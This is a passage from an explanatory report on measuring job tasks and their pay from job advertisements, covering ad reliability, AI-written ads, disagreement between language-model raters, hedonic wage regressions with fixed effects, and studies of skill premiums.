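The low miss rate of 10% may partly reflect chance, because an ad that names six of nine skill types will often include the right one. Customer service appeared in 87% of the linked ads, and character skills, such as being organised, in 97%. I roughly calculated from the published figures that if Daly and colleagues had paired workers with ads at random, about 76% of the main skills that workers named would still have appeared in the ad. The actual figure was about 88%.

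Ads were a better guide to some skills than to others. Specialised computer skills appeared in 39% of all the ads, but in 68% of the ads for workers who mainly used them. For social skills the figures were 90% and 92%, so a mention of social skills barely helped to identify the workers who would mainly use them. The method of linking also favours a match, because where an employer had placed several ads for the same occupation, Daly and colleagues counted a skill if any of the ads mentioned it.

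When an ad didn't mention a worker's main skill, the most likely reason was that the employer had left out a skill the job needed. These workers didn't earn less or leave sooner than others, which might have happened if they were a poor fit for the job. Ads that named the worker's main skill also had 53% more keywords than ads that didn't. An employer who asks for a specific accounting package may see no need to add "computer skills".

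The larger problem is that an ad rarely shows how much of the job a skill takes up. Daly and colleagues used workers' actual wages from the registers to estimate how pay differed between jobs that advertised a skill and jobs that didn't. They then estimated the additional difference for workers who named it as a main skill.

| Skill | Advertised, but not the worker's main skill | Additional difference if it was a main skill |
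|---|---|---|
| Management | +8 log points | +23 log points |
| Cognitive | +14 | +7 |
| Financial | +8 | 0 |
| Writing and language | +7 | −11 |
| Customer service | −1 | −18 |

These estimates control only for year and municipality. Jobs that advertised writing skills paid more, but people who mainly wrote earned less than people whose ads never mentioned writing. A keyword search can't separate these two groups. When Daly and colleagues also control for the other skills and for workers' age, sex, education and experience, the differences shrink, but mainly managing still adds about 10 log points and mainly writing still takes away about 8.

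The study leaves out manual workers and managers, and its ads are at least nine years old. It also compares broad skill types, so it doesn't test whether a language model would extract the right tasks from an ad.

### Wish lists, boilerplate and AI-written ads

Employers can easily add requirements to an ad, so some ads describe an ideal candidate. In the Danish data, the gap between the six skill types advertised and the one main skill reported in the survey overstates this problem, because the survey asked only about main tasks. For example, it would miss the spreadsheet skills of a tax adviser who mainly drafts memos.

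Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that employers ask more of applicants when workers are plentiful and less when they are scarce, even for the same job title at the same firm. A longer list of skills during a hiring slump could therefore be mistaken for a change in the work. Studies that separate tasks from requirements should be less prone to this mistake.

Boilerplate is text that employers reuse whatever the job. In Denmark, character skills appeared in nearly every ad, yet the workers in those jobs were no more likely to name them as a main skill. The Chinese ads contained only 116 million distinct descriptions, so the average description appeared in six or seven ads. Much of this repetition is legitimate, since a firm may advertise the same job in thirty cities. But when Chen and colleagues counted each description once instead of once per ad, their estimate of how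 fast the most exposed occupations were losing ads grew by about a third.

Employers also use AI to write ads. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that 3% to 4% of vacancy postings on LinkedIn contained text that a language model had written or altered. Among small firms, the share approached 10% in engineering and sales, and younger companies used AI text the most. These figures are from early 2025 at the latest, and the share is probably much higher now. A practice owner who asks a chatbot for a bookkeeper ad may get a list of duties typical of bookkeepers, including some that the new hire will never do. Wang and colleagues told their model not to add typical duties, but that instruction doesn't help if another model has already put them in the ad. Ads for the same occupation would then become more alike, even if the jobs varied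 as much as before.

### Disagreement between AI raters

Two language models can also give the same task different scores. To measure how much this matters, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer of GLM rate 44 tasks from a survey of British workers. For each of 25 occupation groups, the models estimated how likely it was that AI could save at least 25% of the time on each task. Henseke and colleagues then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each task was in their own jobs.

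The models ranked jobs by exposure in a broadly similar order. Rank correlations between pairs of models ran from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But their exposure scores differed widely. One model scored under 0.1% of British jobs above 0.5, while another scored 38% above that level.

Changing the threshold had a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the order of the jobs hardly changed. A claim that tax advisers are more exposed than cleaners would therefore probably hold under a different model or threshold, while a claim that 60% of a tax adviser's work is exposed might not. For this reason, Henseke and colleagues use only the ranking in their own estimates.

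They also tested what causes the disagreement. Running the same model again on the same prompt left the order of tasks nearly unchanged, with reliability of 0.96 for one model and 0.89 for another. Changing the wording of the prompt lowered reliability to 0.85. Switching between versions of Google's model lowered it to 0.75, about as much as switching between companies. An exposure score can therefore change when a researcher upgrades to a newer model from the same company.

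Mouchel and colleagues found much more variation from repeated runs. They had models label nearly 19,000 O\*NET tasks and changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. More than 20% of the labels changed. The two results are compatible because Mouchel and colleagues compared the lowest temperature with a high one and counted every task that changed category. A task close to the 50% line can easily change category without much effect on the overall ranking.

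When Mouchel and colleagues gave the models news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do, fewer than 1.6% of labels changed. The new scores were also closer to how people use Anthropic's Claude. Matching current use is an imperfect test of exposure, since people may not yet use AI for everything it can do.

Disagreement between raters can affect some of a study's findings much more than others. Henseke and colleagues' estimate of how pay in exposed occupations has changed since 2022 was negative with all nine models. But once they allowed for the possibility of working from home, their estimate for new online vacancies was positive with seven models and negative with two. A researcher who had used only one model would have seen a clear gain or a clear loss, depending on the model.

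Averaging the nine models raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.75 to 0.96, but it can't remove an error that all nine share. The models were probably trained on much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will change, so their ratings may reflect the prevailing view. Workers' own reports of using AI offer a partial check. When one British worker reported using AI and another didn't, the one who did had the higher score on the index about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But workers who have read the same articles may be quicker to describe their software as AI, so this check isn't fully independent.

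## How a wage gradient is estimated

Once each ad has a salary and a set of task scores, a researcher can estimate how pay varies with the tasks, usually with a **hedonic regression**. This method splits the price of a bundle into amounts for each of its features, even when the features aren't sold separately. For example, if houses with gardens sell for $20,000 more than otherwise similar houses, the regression attributes $20,000 to the garden. In a job ad, the bundle is the job and the price is the posted pay.

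### The regression

A typical version for job ads is:

ln w<sub>i</sub> = α + βT<sub>i</sub> + γX<sub>i</sub> + occupation + place + firm + year + ε<sub>i</sub>

- **ln w<sub>i</sub>** is the logarithm of the pay in ad i, usually the midpoint if the employer gives a range.
- **α** is a constant, the starting level of log pay.
- **T<sub>i</sub>** is the task measure, such as the share of the job's tasks that are advisory. A regression with several kinds of task has a separate β for each.
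- **X<sub>i</sub>** stands for the ad's other stated features, such as the years of education and experience required, and γ is the pay that goes with them.
- **Occupation, place, firm and year** are fixed effects. Each firm, for example, gets its own amount, which the regression adds to the log pay in all of that firm's ads.
- **ε<sub>i</sub>** is the part of log pay that the other terms miss.

If the wage gradient, β, is 0.3, an ad with ten percentage points more advisory work offers about 3% higher pay than an ad from the same firm, occupation, place and year with the same stated requirements. The regression compares different jobs rather than following one job as its advisory work grows.

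Researchers can interpret β as the raise that would follow from adding advisory work to a job only if they assume that ε is unrelated to T. This means that no factor missing from the regression both affects pay and varies with the amount of advisory work. Most disputes about wage gradients are about this assumption.

Studies also report R², the share of the variation in log pay that the regression accounts for. A regression with a high R² predicts pay well, but its estimate of β can still be badly wrong.

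### A worked example of fixed effects

Suppose two firms each advertise two jobs.

| Firm | Share of analytic tasks | Posted pay |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | $60,000 |
| B | 0.4 | $64,000 |
| A | 0.6 | $90,000 |
| A | 0.8 | $94,000 |

A regression without fixed effects draws one line through all four ads. The average share is 0.5 and the average pay is $77,000. To get the slope, multiply each ad's distance from the average share by its distance from the average pay, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances in the share. In thousands of dollars:

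(0.3 × 17 + 0.1 × 13 + 0.1 × 13 + 0.3 × 17) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 12.8 / 0.2 = 64

This is $64,000 for a whole unit of task share, or $6,400 for each 0.1.

With a fixed effect for each firm, the regression compares each ad with its own firm's average. Firms A and B each pay $4,000 more for 0.2 more analytic work, so the slope is $2,000 for each 0.1. The other $4,400 of the raw gradient, about 69%, comes from firm A paying $22,000 more than firm B for the same mix of tasks.

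The raw slope is steep because the two firms advertise very different work. Their averages differ by 0.4 in analytic share and $30,000 in pay, a slope of $7,500 for each 0.1. Differences between the firms make up 80% of the variation in analytic share, and the slope within firms is $2,000, so the raw slope is 0.8 × $7,500 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $6,400. With log pay, which most studies would use, the raw slope is 8.4 log points and the within-firm slope is 2.7, so differences between the firms account for 68% of the raw slope.

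If firm A is simply generous, the smaller figure of $2,000 is closer to what analytic work is worth. But firm A may pay more because it has built its business around analytic work and its staff produce more as a result. In that case, the firm fixed effect would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

Fixed effects also magnify the effect of mistakes in reading the ads. If a large set of ads had the same spread of pay and tasks as these four, and the software's task scores were typically off by 0.1 at random, the errors would cut the raw slope by about a sixth. They would halve the slope within firms, where the true differences in task share are small. A small gradient within firms may therefore mean either that the tasks are worth little or that the scores are noisy.

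### How much of posted pay goes with the firm

The same example shows how economists divide up the spread of pay. Each salary is a constant plus a task part ($2,000 for each 0.1 of analytic share) and, at firm A, a firm part of $22,000. The variance of the four salaries, in thousands of dollars squared, is 229. Tasks account for 20 of this (9%) and firms for 121 (53%). The remaining 88 (38%) arises because the better-paying firm also has the more analytic jobs, which economists call **sorting**.

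Zhu (2023) made this split in *Posted Wage Inequality* with 4 million ads from Lagou, a Chinese job board that specialises in internet and IT companies. A third of the ads were for computer jobs and the rest for other work, such as design, sales and administration.

To identify skills from the data, Zhu used a Lasso, a type of regression that sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero. It kept 3,144 of 109,123 words and phrases as useful for predicting pay. Software sorted these into eight groups according to how employers used them, and Zhu condensed each group into three numbers per ad. The main estimates leave out the group that covers perks and benefits.

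| What the regression includes | Job | Firm | Sorting | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and experience | 28.3% | 21.2% | 13.7% | 36.7% |
| Education, experience and occupation | 40.7% | 17.9% | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| Education, experience and skills from the text | 45.0% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 27.2% |

Firms seemed to account for 21% of the variation in pay when Zhu controlled only for education and experience. That share fell by more than a third when the regression also included the ads' descriptions of the work. The estimated firm effect therefore partly reflects differences between jobs that the researcher hasn't recorded.

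In the last row, occupation-specific skills and tasks alone accounted for 10.8% of the variation in pay, and required experience for 11.5%. General skills such as communication and logical thinking accounted for 0.2%.

The split assumes that a firm pays the same premium for every kind of job, but Zhu's results cast doubt on this. Firms that paid computer staff 10 log points above the going rate paid administrative staff only about 4 above it, on average. When Zhu allowed each firm's premium to differ between broad occupations, the firm share rose from 13.6% to 18.2% and the sorting share from 14.2% to 19.6%. So a single fixed effect for the New York firm might subtract too little from its tax advisers' pay and too much from its invoice clerks' pay.

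Sorting also grew, from 10% of the variation in 2014–2016 to 18% in 2019–2020. A change in sorting can change the raw gradient over time even if no firm changes what it pays for any task. In the two-firm example, this would happen if firm A took over some of firm B's analytic jobs.

### What each control removes

Every control narrows the comparison, and each can narrow it too far.

| Control | What it removes | When it removes too much |
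|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Pay gaps between, say, nurses and accountants | The tasks determine which occupation the job belongs to |
| Place | Differences in local pay and living costs | Some work clusters in expensive cities because it is more productive there |
| Firm | The employer's general level of pay, and its habits in writing ads | The firm pays more because of how it organises the work |
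| Education | Pay for a degree, whatever the work | Only people with the degree can do the work |
| Experience | Pay for seniority | Senior staff do the more valuable tasks |

For example, if the New York firm's invoice-entry and tax jobs fall into different official occupations, a regression with occupation fixed effects would not compare the two ads, and the 20% premium for tax advice would drop out of the estimate. How the regression treats seniority also affects estimates of how pay in exposed jobs has changed since 2022.

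Controlling for occupation leaves more variation in AI exposure in some occupations than in others. Chen and colleagues found that the tasks in ads for production workers had an average AI exposure of about 0.17 in the lowest wage band and 0.48 in the highest, where the ads described quality documentation and process coordination. Java developers had nearly the same tasks at every level of experience. An estimate of how pay varies with exposure within occupations would probably depend a lot on the ads for production workers and little on those for Java developers.

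Deming and Kahn show how much a coefficient can change when controls are added. Only 13% of their ads for professional jobs stated pay, so they used the official average wage for each occupation in each metropolitan area. They compared this wage with the share of ads in the same occupation and area that asked for each skill.

| Controls, in addition to the ten skill groups, education and experience | Cognitive skills, 10 points more ads | Social skills, 10 points more ads | One more year of education | R² |
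|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.1 log points | +4.3 | +13.1 | 0.70 |
| Basic set | +2.5 | +3.0 | +7.6 | 0.85 |
| Detailed set, with area and detailed occupation | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 0.94 |

The coefficient on cognitive skills more than doubled before it fell, so a raw gradient can be too small as well as too large. The education coefficient fell from 13 log points to under 1 because occupations differ greatly in the education they require, and the occupation effects had already absorbed most of the pay that goes with a degree. The fall therefore doesn't show that education is almost worthless. The occupation effects would also absorb most of the pay that goes with any task that varies mainly between occupations.

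The detailed set leaves comparisons such as Deming and Kahn's example of computer programmers. Hourly pay for programmers was about 25% higher in Washington, DC, than in Manchester-Nashua, New Hampshire, and 35% of the Washington ads asked for social skills, compared with 21% in New Hampshire. Washington is also more expensive. An area fixed effect removes the pay gap that all occupations share, and the regression uses any extra gap for programmers.

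### Why a coefficient is not the price of a task

An employer can't buy ten percentage points of tax advice separately, because the person who gives it also answers emails, checks figures and has a licence.

The shares of a job's tasks add up to one, so more of one task means less of another, and the regression has to leave out one task as the baseline. Suppose that moving a tenth of a job from bookkeeping to advice goes with 3% more pay, and moving a tenth from administration to advice goes with 5% more. The coefficient on advice is then 3% for each tenth if the regression leaves out bookkeeping, and 5% if it leaves out administration. Both are correct, because each measures the pay difference between advice and the omitted task, not the pay for advice on its own.

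Employers also tend to ask for certain skills together. Across the firms in Deming and Kahn's data, the correlation between asking for cognitive skills and asking for social skills was 0.64, and between social and character skills it was 0.69. When two skills nearly always appear together, a regression gives little evidence about what either is worth alone. Deming and Kahn added the share of ads that asked for both cognitive and social skills. With no other controls, the coefficient on cognitive skills fell from +0.11 to −0.41 and the one on social skills from +0.43 to −0.09, while the coefficient on the combination was +1.32. With the detailed controls, all three were positive but small.

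In the Chinese ads, however, Zhu found that the premium for jobs asking for both skills was slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate premiums.

Workers also choose jobs. People who are unusually good at persuading clients tend to end up in advisory jobs, and part of the high pay there is for that talent. The requirements in an ad capture only part of such talent, so if the small-town bookkeeper moved into tax advice, her pay might rise by much less than the gradient.

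Features that the ad leaves out cause a similar problem, and the size of the error follows a simple formula:

estimated gradient = true gradient + (pay for the missing feature × how much of it comes with the task)

Suppose the true gradient is 3% for each extra tenth of advisory work. Each extra tenth also tends to come with half a year more experience, which the ads don't mention, and a year of experience raises pay by 4%. The estimate will then be 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5%. Zhu argues that missing skills are probably correlated with the listed ones in this way, which makes both the skill coefficients and the firm effects too high. Zhu deals with this by assuming that employers' ads list everything they use to set pay. That is a strong assumption, since one in ten of the Danish workers in Daly and colleagues' study mainly used a skill that their employer's ad hadn't mentioned.

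Zhu also tested how much the pay premiums for the usual broad skill categories reflect other differences between jobs. Among Chinese ads for the same occupation with the same education and experience requirements, those that mentioned cognitive skills offered 4.5 log points more. The premium fell to 1.1 log points once the regression included the detailed skills from the text. This drop overstates the role of other differences, because the detailed skills include phrases such as "data analysis" and "statistics", which are cognitive skills themselves.

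Other words in an ad can stand for something different from their plain meaning. In Zhu's Lasso, the phrase that raised predicted pay most was "14th month pay", an annual bonus, at 15 log points. "Two-day weekend" lowered it by 10, probably because better-paying employers take the weekend for granted and don't mention it, rather than because employers pay less in exchange for Saturdays off. Deming and Kahn decline to interpret their coefficient on character skills, because asking for them may be a sign of a low-paid job where the employer wants obedience.

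### Predicting pay from the whole text

A short list of skills may leave things out, so a researcher can give the whole ad to a language model instead. Bana (2021), in *Using Language Models to Understand Wage Premia*, did this with US ads from April to December 2019. Most of the salaries came from fields that recruiters fill in on job sites, and many sites don't show those fields in the ad. About 60% of the ads therefore had a salary, far more than state one in their text.

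Bana used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word into a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it, so "python" gets different numbers in an ad for a programmer and an article about snakes. Further layers reduce each ad to 64 numbers and then to a predicted salary. Bana trained the model on 855,477 ads and tested it on 214,281 others, so it couldn't score well by memorising ads.

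In the current version of *work2vec*, the model accounts for 73% of the variation in salaries, twelve percentage points more than a model that uses only occupation and location. In the 2021 draft, the figures were 87% for the full text, 76.5% for Burning Glass's 648 skill groups, and 69.5% for occupation and location. Because the headline figures dropped so much on revision, the draft is a better guide to the ranking of the methods than to the size of the gaps between them.

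The twelve points show that ads contain information about pay beyond occupation and place, but not that this information is about tasks. A model that uses the full text can also learn from the name of a well-known employer, the list of benefits or the style of the writing. It also provides no β, because its thousands of internal weights don't correspond to particular tasks.

Bana gets around this with **text injection**, which means adding a phrase to thousands of ads, running them through the model again and averaging the change in predicted salary. In the 2021 draft, adding the name of a certificate, "Project Management Professional", raised predicted pay by 1.2 log points, or about $580 a year. The institute that awards the certificate advertises that the median US holder earns 25% more. The gap is probably due to the many other ways in which holders differ from people without the certificate.

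The injected phrase can also change predicted pay for reasons unrelated to the certificate it names. A junior certificate from the same institute raised predicted pay by 7.3 log points, six times as much as the senior one. Bana expects a junior certificate to matter more in low-paid jobs, and suggests that ads may use the senior certificate's name, "project management professional", without meaning the certificate. A business-analysis certificate with "Agile" in its name raised predicted pay by between 4.7 and 6 log points, but Bana warns that the model may be responding to the word "agile", which is common in ads for software jobs.

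Text injection also works only for small changes. Adding a physician's licence to a receptionist ad would describe a different job, and the model's training data would include no such ads. For the same reason, text injection would be a poor way to value the CPA licence in the New York tax ad, or to estimate how pay would change if AI took over half of an accountant's tasks.

### How the choice of categories changes the estimates

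Most studies still use a fixed list of skills or tasks, and the choice of list matters a good deal. *Skill requirements in job advertisements* (Ao, Horvath and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of sorting skills on the same 1.16 million ads from the British job site Reed in 2018. Two were lists from economics, one of five task types, such as "nonroutine analytic" and "routine manual", and the other of Deming and Kahn's ten skill groups. The third was a European dictionary of skills. For these three, an ad's score for a skill was mainly the fraction of that skill's keywords that appeared in the ad.

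The fourth was a topic model, which needs no list. It groups words that tend to appear together, and it found 24 topics in the ads. Each ad has 24 weights, one per topic, that add up to one. An ad for an accountant might be 70% finance, 20% administration and 10% management.

Ao and colleagues ran the same wage regression on each set of scores, controlling for contract type, month and county. The R² was 0.20 to 0.23 with the three expert lists and about 0.45 with the topic model. Ao and colleagues conclude that the topic model better captures the skills in the ads.

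For the expert lists, much of the explained variation in pay came from the controls. Without them, the five task types accounted for only 10% of the variation and the ten skill groups for 13%. The gap between the lists and the topics may therefore be even wider than in the headline figures.

But a better fit doesn't necessarily mean better measures of skill. The regressions had no control for occupation or industry, and several of the topics look like industries, such as finance and accounting, education, and health services. The topic model may predict pay well largely because it separates teachers from accountants, which an occupation fixed effect would also do. The topics are also harder to interpret. Two of them are about sales, and it is hard to say what a coefficient on either one means.

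The choice of list changed the coefficients as well as the fit. Deming and Kahn designed their cognitive group to match the older "nonroutine analytic" type. But in the British ads, a job that scored one standard deviation higher on nonroutine analytic tasks paid about 13% more, while one that scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive skills paid about 2% more. The analytic type includes words such as "planning" and "evaluating". The ten-group list has separate groups for project management and finance, which had premiums of about 11% and 6%, so those groups probably accounted for much of the pay difference that the older list attributed to analytic tasks. A researcher using these ads to estimate the premium for analytic work in Britain could have reported either 13% or 2%.

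## Do ads that ask for more valuable tasks pay more?

Employers usually offer more for work that researchers class as more valuable, but how much more depends on how the researchers define value and which ads they compare. A large raw premium often shrinks to a few percent when researchers compare similar jobs at the same employer.

### What researchers mean by task value

**Task value** measures what a task is worth in the labour market. Researchers usually infer it from wages and use the term in three senses.

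- **The coefficient on the task in a wage regression.** The 20% that the New York firm adds for tax advice is an estimate of this kind.
- **The average wage of the people who do the task.** Suppose bookkeeping clerks and accountants spend equal time reconciling bank statements. The official medians for the two occupations work out at about $24 and $40 an hour, so reconciling statements would be worth about $32 an hour.
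- **The worth of a skill in combination with others.** Python may add little to the pay of a programmer, whose colleagues all know it, and a lot to the pay of a tax adviser who could use it to check thousands of returns.

The same task can be valuable by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, reconciling statements could be worth $32 an hour at average wages but have a negative coefficient if accountants who do a lot of it earn less than other accountants.

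A skill can also be important to employers and still have a small coefficient, because the coefficient reflects differences between jobs. *LLM Meets Job Advertisements* (Rony, 2026) used GPT-4 to extract skills from UK ads from 2016 to 2022. About 90% of the ads asked for interpersonal skills, which carried no significant pay premium, probably because nearly every employer wants them. Computing and communications skills, which about 55% of ads mentioned, carried a premium of about 7%.

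### Tasks valued at average wages

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) uses the average-wage definition. The company matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks and values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who perform it. The average value of tasks on Claude.ai, its consumer product, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026. The main reasons were that people asked more simple factual questions, such as those about sports results or the weather, and that coding moved to another Anthropic product. The fall reflects a change in what people used Claude.ai for and does not show whether its answers became less useful.

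Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) similarly values each task at the median wage of the occupation that typically does it. Conversations about marketing managers' tasks ($80 an hour) used about 2.5 times as much computing, measured by the amount of text processed, as those about editors' tasks ($37). But conversations about pharmacists' tasks ($68) used only a twentieth as much as those about statistical assistants' tasks ($24). Pharmacists' pay presumably reflects their licence and their responsibility for patients, so even a quick question about a medicine gets a high value.

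In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) use the wage value of skills to estimate how much US work AI can technically perform. They matched more than 32,000 skills in 923 occupations to over 13,000 AI tools, then weighted each skill by its importance and prevalence in the occupation. They estimate that existing tools can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. They stress that this estimate doesn't predict job losses.

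If AI tools could perform 40% of an accountant's skills by weight, those skills would have a wage value of about $33,500 at the official median of $83,680. This calculation values data entry and client advice at the same rate if the same accountant does both. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that wage weighting hides differences within occupations. A wage-weighted index is a reasonable way to add up work across the economy, but it can't show which of an accountant's tasks the employer pays for.

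### Why average wages can make the explanation circular

Valuing tasks by average wages causes a bigger problem when a researcher uses those values to explain pay. Accountants' wages help to set the value of the tasks accountants do, so a finding that accountants earn more because they do valuable tasks is partly circular.

An invented labour market with four occupations shows how strong this effect can be. Each occupation does one task.

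| Occupation | Task | Hourly pay | Task value, own pay included | Task value, own pay left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $20 | $30 | $40 |
| 2 | A | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| 3 | B | $40 | $50 | $60 |
| 4 | B | $60 | $50 | $40 |

Task B is worth $20 more than task A, and the occupations that do task B pay $20 more on average, so a regression of pay on task value gives a slope of 1. The slope would be 1 for any salaries that made the two averages differ, because each task's value is the average pay of the occupations that do it. The regression would therefore show that more valuable tasks pay more even if employers set pay at random.

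The last column gives each occupation a task value based only on the pay of the other occupation that does the same task. The slope between pay and task value is now zero. Occupations 2 and 3 both pay $40 but have task values of $20 and $60, while the lowest-paid and highest-paid occupations have the same task value. The apparent link between pay and task value came entirely from including each occupation's own pay in its task value.

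Sharing each task among more occupations weakens the built-in link but doesn't remove it. If 100 occupations did task A, each would contribute only 1% of the task's value. The regression would explain much less of the variation in pay, but the slope would still be 1.

Leaving out an occupation's own wage reduces the circularity but doesn't always remove it. A researcher who leaves out accountants when valuing financial analysis might still include financial analysts, who earn a lot for some of the same reasons, such as having a degree. Leaving out the whole family of related occupations is safer. With job ads, the researcher should leave out all of an employer's ads rather than just one, since employers often reuse text.

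### Skills and pay across cities and firms

Deming and Kahn avoided this circularity because they grouped skills by meaning before looking at pay. But they used official pay figures, so every ad for an accountant in New York has the same pay in their data, whatever the employer offered. Their results therefore show whether an occupation pays more in cities where more of its ads ask for a skill, not whether the individual ads that ask for the skill pay more.

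With the most detailed controls, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of ads asking only for cognitive skills was associated with about 0.5% higher pay. The same rise in ads asking only for social skills was associated with 0.2% higher pay, which was not statistically significant. For ads asking for both, the figure was about 1.4%, twice the sum of the other two. A firm that wants an accountant to analyse a client's taxes and explain them may therefore be paying mostly for the combination.

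They also found that, among 3,622 publicly traded firms, those with a ten-percentage-point higher share of ads asking for cognitive skills had about 3.8% higher revenue per worker, after controlling for industry, occupation and place. This suggests that demand for these skills is associated with more productive firms as well as better-paid labour markets. However, successful firms may simply be able to afford more analysts, and the comparison covers only large, listed firms.

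Josten, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *What Skills Pay More?*, repeated this analysis for two periods to see whether the premiums lasted. They used 1.3 million US ads for professional jobs from the websites of large listed companies. The ads don't give pay, so the researchers matched each one to official pay for its occupation and state. They grouped keywords that tended to appear together into nine sets of skills. For seven of these sets, the table shows how much higher or lower pay was when the share of ads asking for those skills was ten percentage points higher.

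| Skill group | 2014–15 | 2018 to early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Big data (such as Hadoop) | +1.85% | −1.21% |
| Cloud computing | +0.57% | −0.37% |
| Programming | −0.95% | −1.09% |
| Research | +0.44% | +0.59% |
| Interpersonal and organised | −0.36% | −0.73% |
| Collaborative leadership | Not significant | +0.3% |
| Machine learning | Absent from ads | +5.83% |

Josten and colleagues conclude that employers pay extra for the newest data skills and stop doing so as the skills become established. They explain the negative figure for programming by saying that top employers take Java for granted and mention it only in ads for less senior jobs. If so, learning to program would not lower anyone's pay.

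The machine-learning figure is fragile. Only 0.19% of ads in the later period asked for machine-learning skills, and the share was just 0.4% even for application developers, one of the occupations with the highest shares. A rise of ten percentage points is therefore far outside the data. A rise of 0.4 points would go with about 0.2% higher pay, which could easily come from something else about the states where firms advertise for these skills, such as higher pay for all software developers.

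### The value of skills in combination

Stephany and Teutloff studied combinations of skills directly, using 49,884 projects that US freelancers completed between 2014 and 2022. They estimated a premium for each of 962 skills, controlling for the year, the broad type of work and the freelancer's experience. The average premium was 8%. They then linked skills that freelancers used in the same project and tested whether the skills linked to a given skill helped predict its premium.

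Stephany and Teutloff faced the same circularity that arises in the four-occupation example. If a client pays a high rate for a project that needs both Python and machine learning, that rate raises the premium for both skills, and each will seem valuable because the other is. To reduce this, they calculated the value of a skill's neighbours only from projects that did not use the skill itself.

When a skill's three closest neighbours had premiums ten percentage points higher, its own premium was about 7.6 points higher. Skills with more neighbours, and a more varied set of them, also had higher premiums. Supply, demand and a skill's field explained 10% of the variation in premiums. Adding these three measures of how skills combine raised this to 46%.

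The pay premium for the same skill also depended on the freelancer's field. Software and technology skills had premiums about seven times as large for marketing freelancers as for technology freelancers, and ten times as large for those in finance and law.

Stephany and Teutloff don't claim that combining skills causes higher pay. Their method removes shared projects but not shared workers, so a very good freelancer who charges high rates on every project can still raise the premiums of several neighbouring skills. Freelancers also work alone on short online projects, so the results may not hold for an accountant who can ask a colleague for help with Python.

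### New skills in 53 million ads

Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, could use the pay stated in job ads because US employers now include it much more often. They analysed 53.4 million US ads that Lightcast collected between 2020 and 2024, using the midpoint when an ad gave a pay range. They asked whether employers pay more for skills that have only recently appeared in ads, rather than ranking skills by wages.

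They class a skill as new if less than 1% of the ads that listed it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in 2010 or 2011. Power BI, TikTok and ChatGPT are new by this definition, but Microsoft Office is not. They found 2,046 new skills, and 9% of the ads listed at least one. Some entries look like mistakes in reading the ads. For example, the skills shown for elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, include a C++ programming library.

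Without controls for the employer, ads with a new skill offered 6.5% more than others. The next table adds controls for the firm. The middle column compares ads from the same firm and year, with separate controls for occupation and county. The last column also controls for every combination of industry, occupation, county and year. All the figures hold constant the number of skills listed, so they compare an ad with a new skill to one with an older skill in its place.

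| The ad lists | Extra pay, firm controls | Extra pay, tightest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any new skill | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| One new skill | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Two | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Three | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Four or more | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| A new skill for building AI tools | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| A new skill for using AI tools | 4.0% | 1.4% |

With the firm controls, the premium for any new skill was about 6% for managers, 4% to 5% for professionals and 2% to 3% for clerical and elementary workers. But the premium was smallest in the middle third of occupations by pay, at 2.5%, compared with 3.5% in the lowest-paid third and 5.8% in the highest-paid third.

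The kind of skill mattered more than whether it was new. Ads that asked for new information technology skills offered about 9% more pay, while ads that asked for new skills in media, science and research, and some other fields offered 3% to 4% less. Koll and colleagues suggest that some new skills are signs that work is becoming more standardised. For example, a firm might ask for experience with a new booking system because the system has made the job simpler.

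New job titles made almost no difference to advertised pay. With the tightest controls, ads with a new title but no new skills offered 0.3% less than other ads, while ads with both offered about 3.6% more. So an employer who renames a bookkeeper job "finance automation associate" but asks for the same skills is unlikely to offer more money.

The premium stayed positive in several checks, including one that dropped recruitment agencies, but it fell to about 1.4% when Koll and colleagues kept only ads with a single pay figure. Their regressions also don't control for the education or experience employers require. Within one firm and occupation, an ad for a senior analyst may be more likely to mention Power BI than an ad for a junior one. A gap of half a year's experience, as in the earlier example of advisory work, would account for 2 percentage points of the 4.4% premium.

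### The patent instrument

Koll and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of the premium that comes from new technology. They used the number of breakthrough patents related to the skills in an ad as an **instrumental variable**, a factor that affects whether the ad lists a new skill but has no other link to pay.

They measured how similar the text of each patent was to earlier and later patents. A breakthrough patent is unlike earlier ones but similar to those of the following five years, and they kept the top tenth of patents from 2010 to 2016 on this measure. A language model then matched these patents to descriptions of skills.

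The calculation divides the extra pay associated with patents by the associated increase in the likelihood that an ad lists a new skill. For example, if ads linked to 100 more patents offer 4.4% more pay and are 20 percentage points more likely to list a new skill, the premium for a new skill is 4.4 / 0.20 = 22%. This method attributes all the extra pay to the new skills.

Their estimate was about 25% with the firm controls and 11% with the tightest controls. When they gave more weight to frequently cited patents, the estimate rose to about 62%. They argue that the instrument picks out the skills closest to the technological frontier, which are worth the most, and corrects for errors in identifying new skills.

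These figures are probably much too high, because patents can be linked to pay in ways that don't involve new skills. About 88% of all the ads listed at least one skill related to a breakthrough patent, but only 9% listed a new skill. Many of the patents therefore relate to older technical skills, which employers also pay for. If 3.4 of the 4.4 percentage points in the example were pay for knowing an older programming language, the true premium for a new skill would be 1 / 0.20 = 5%.

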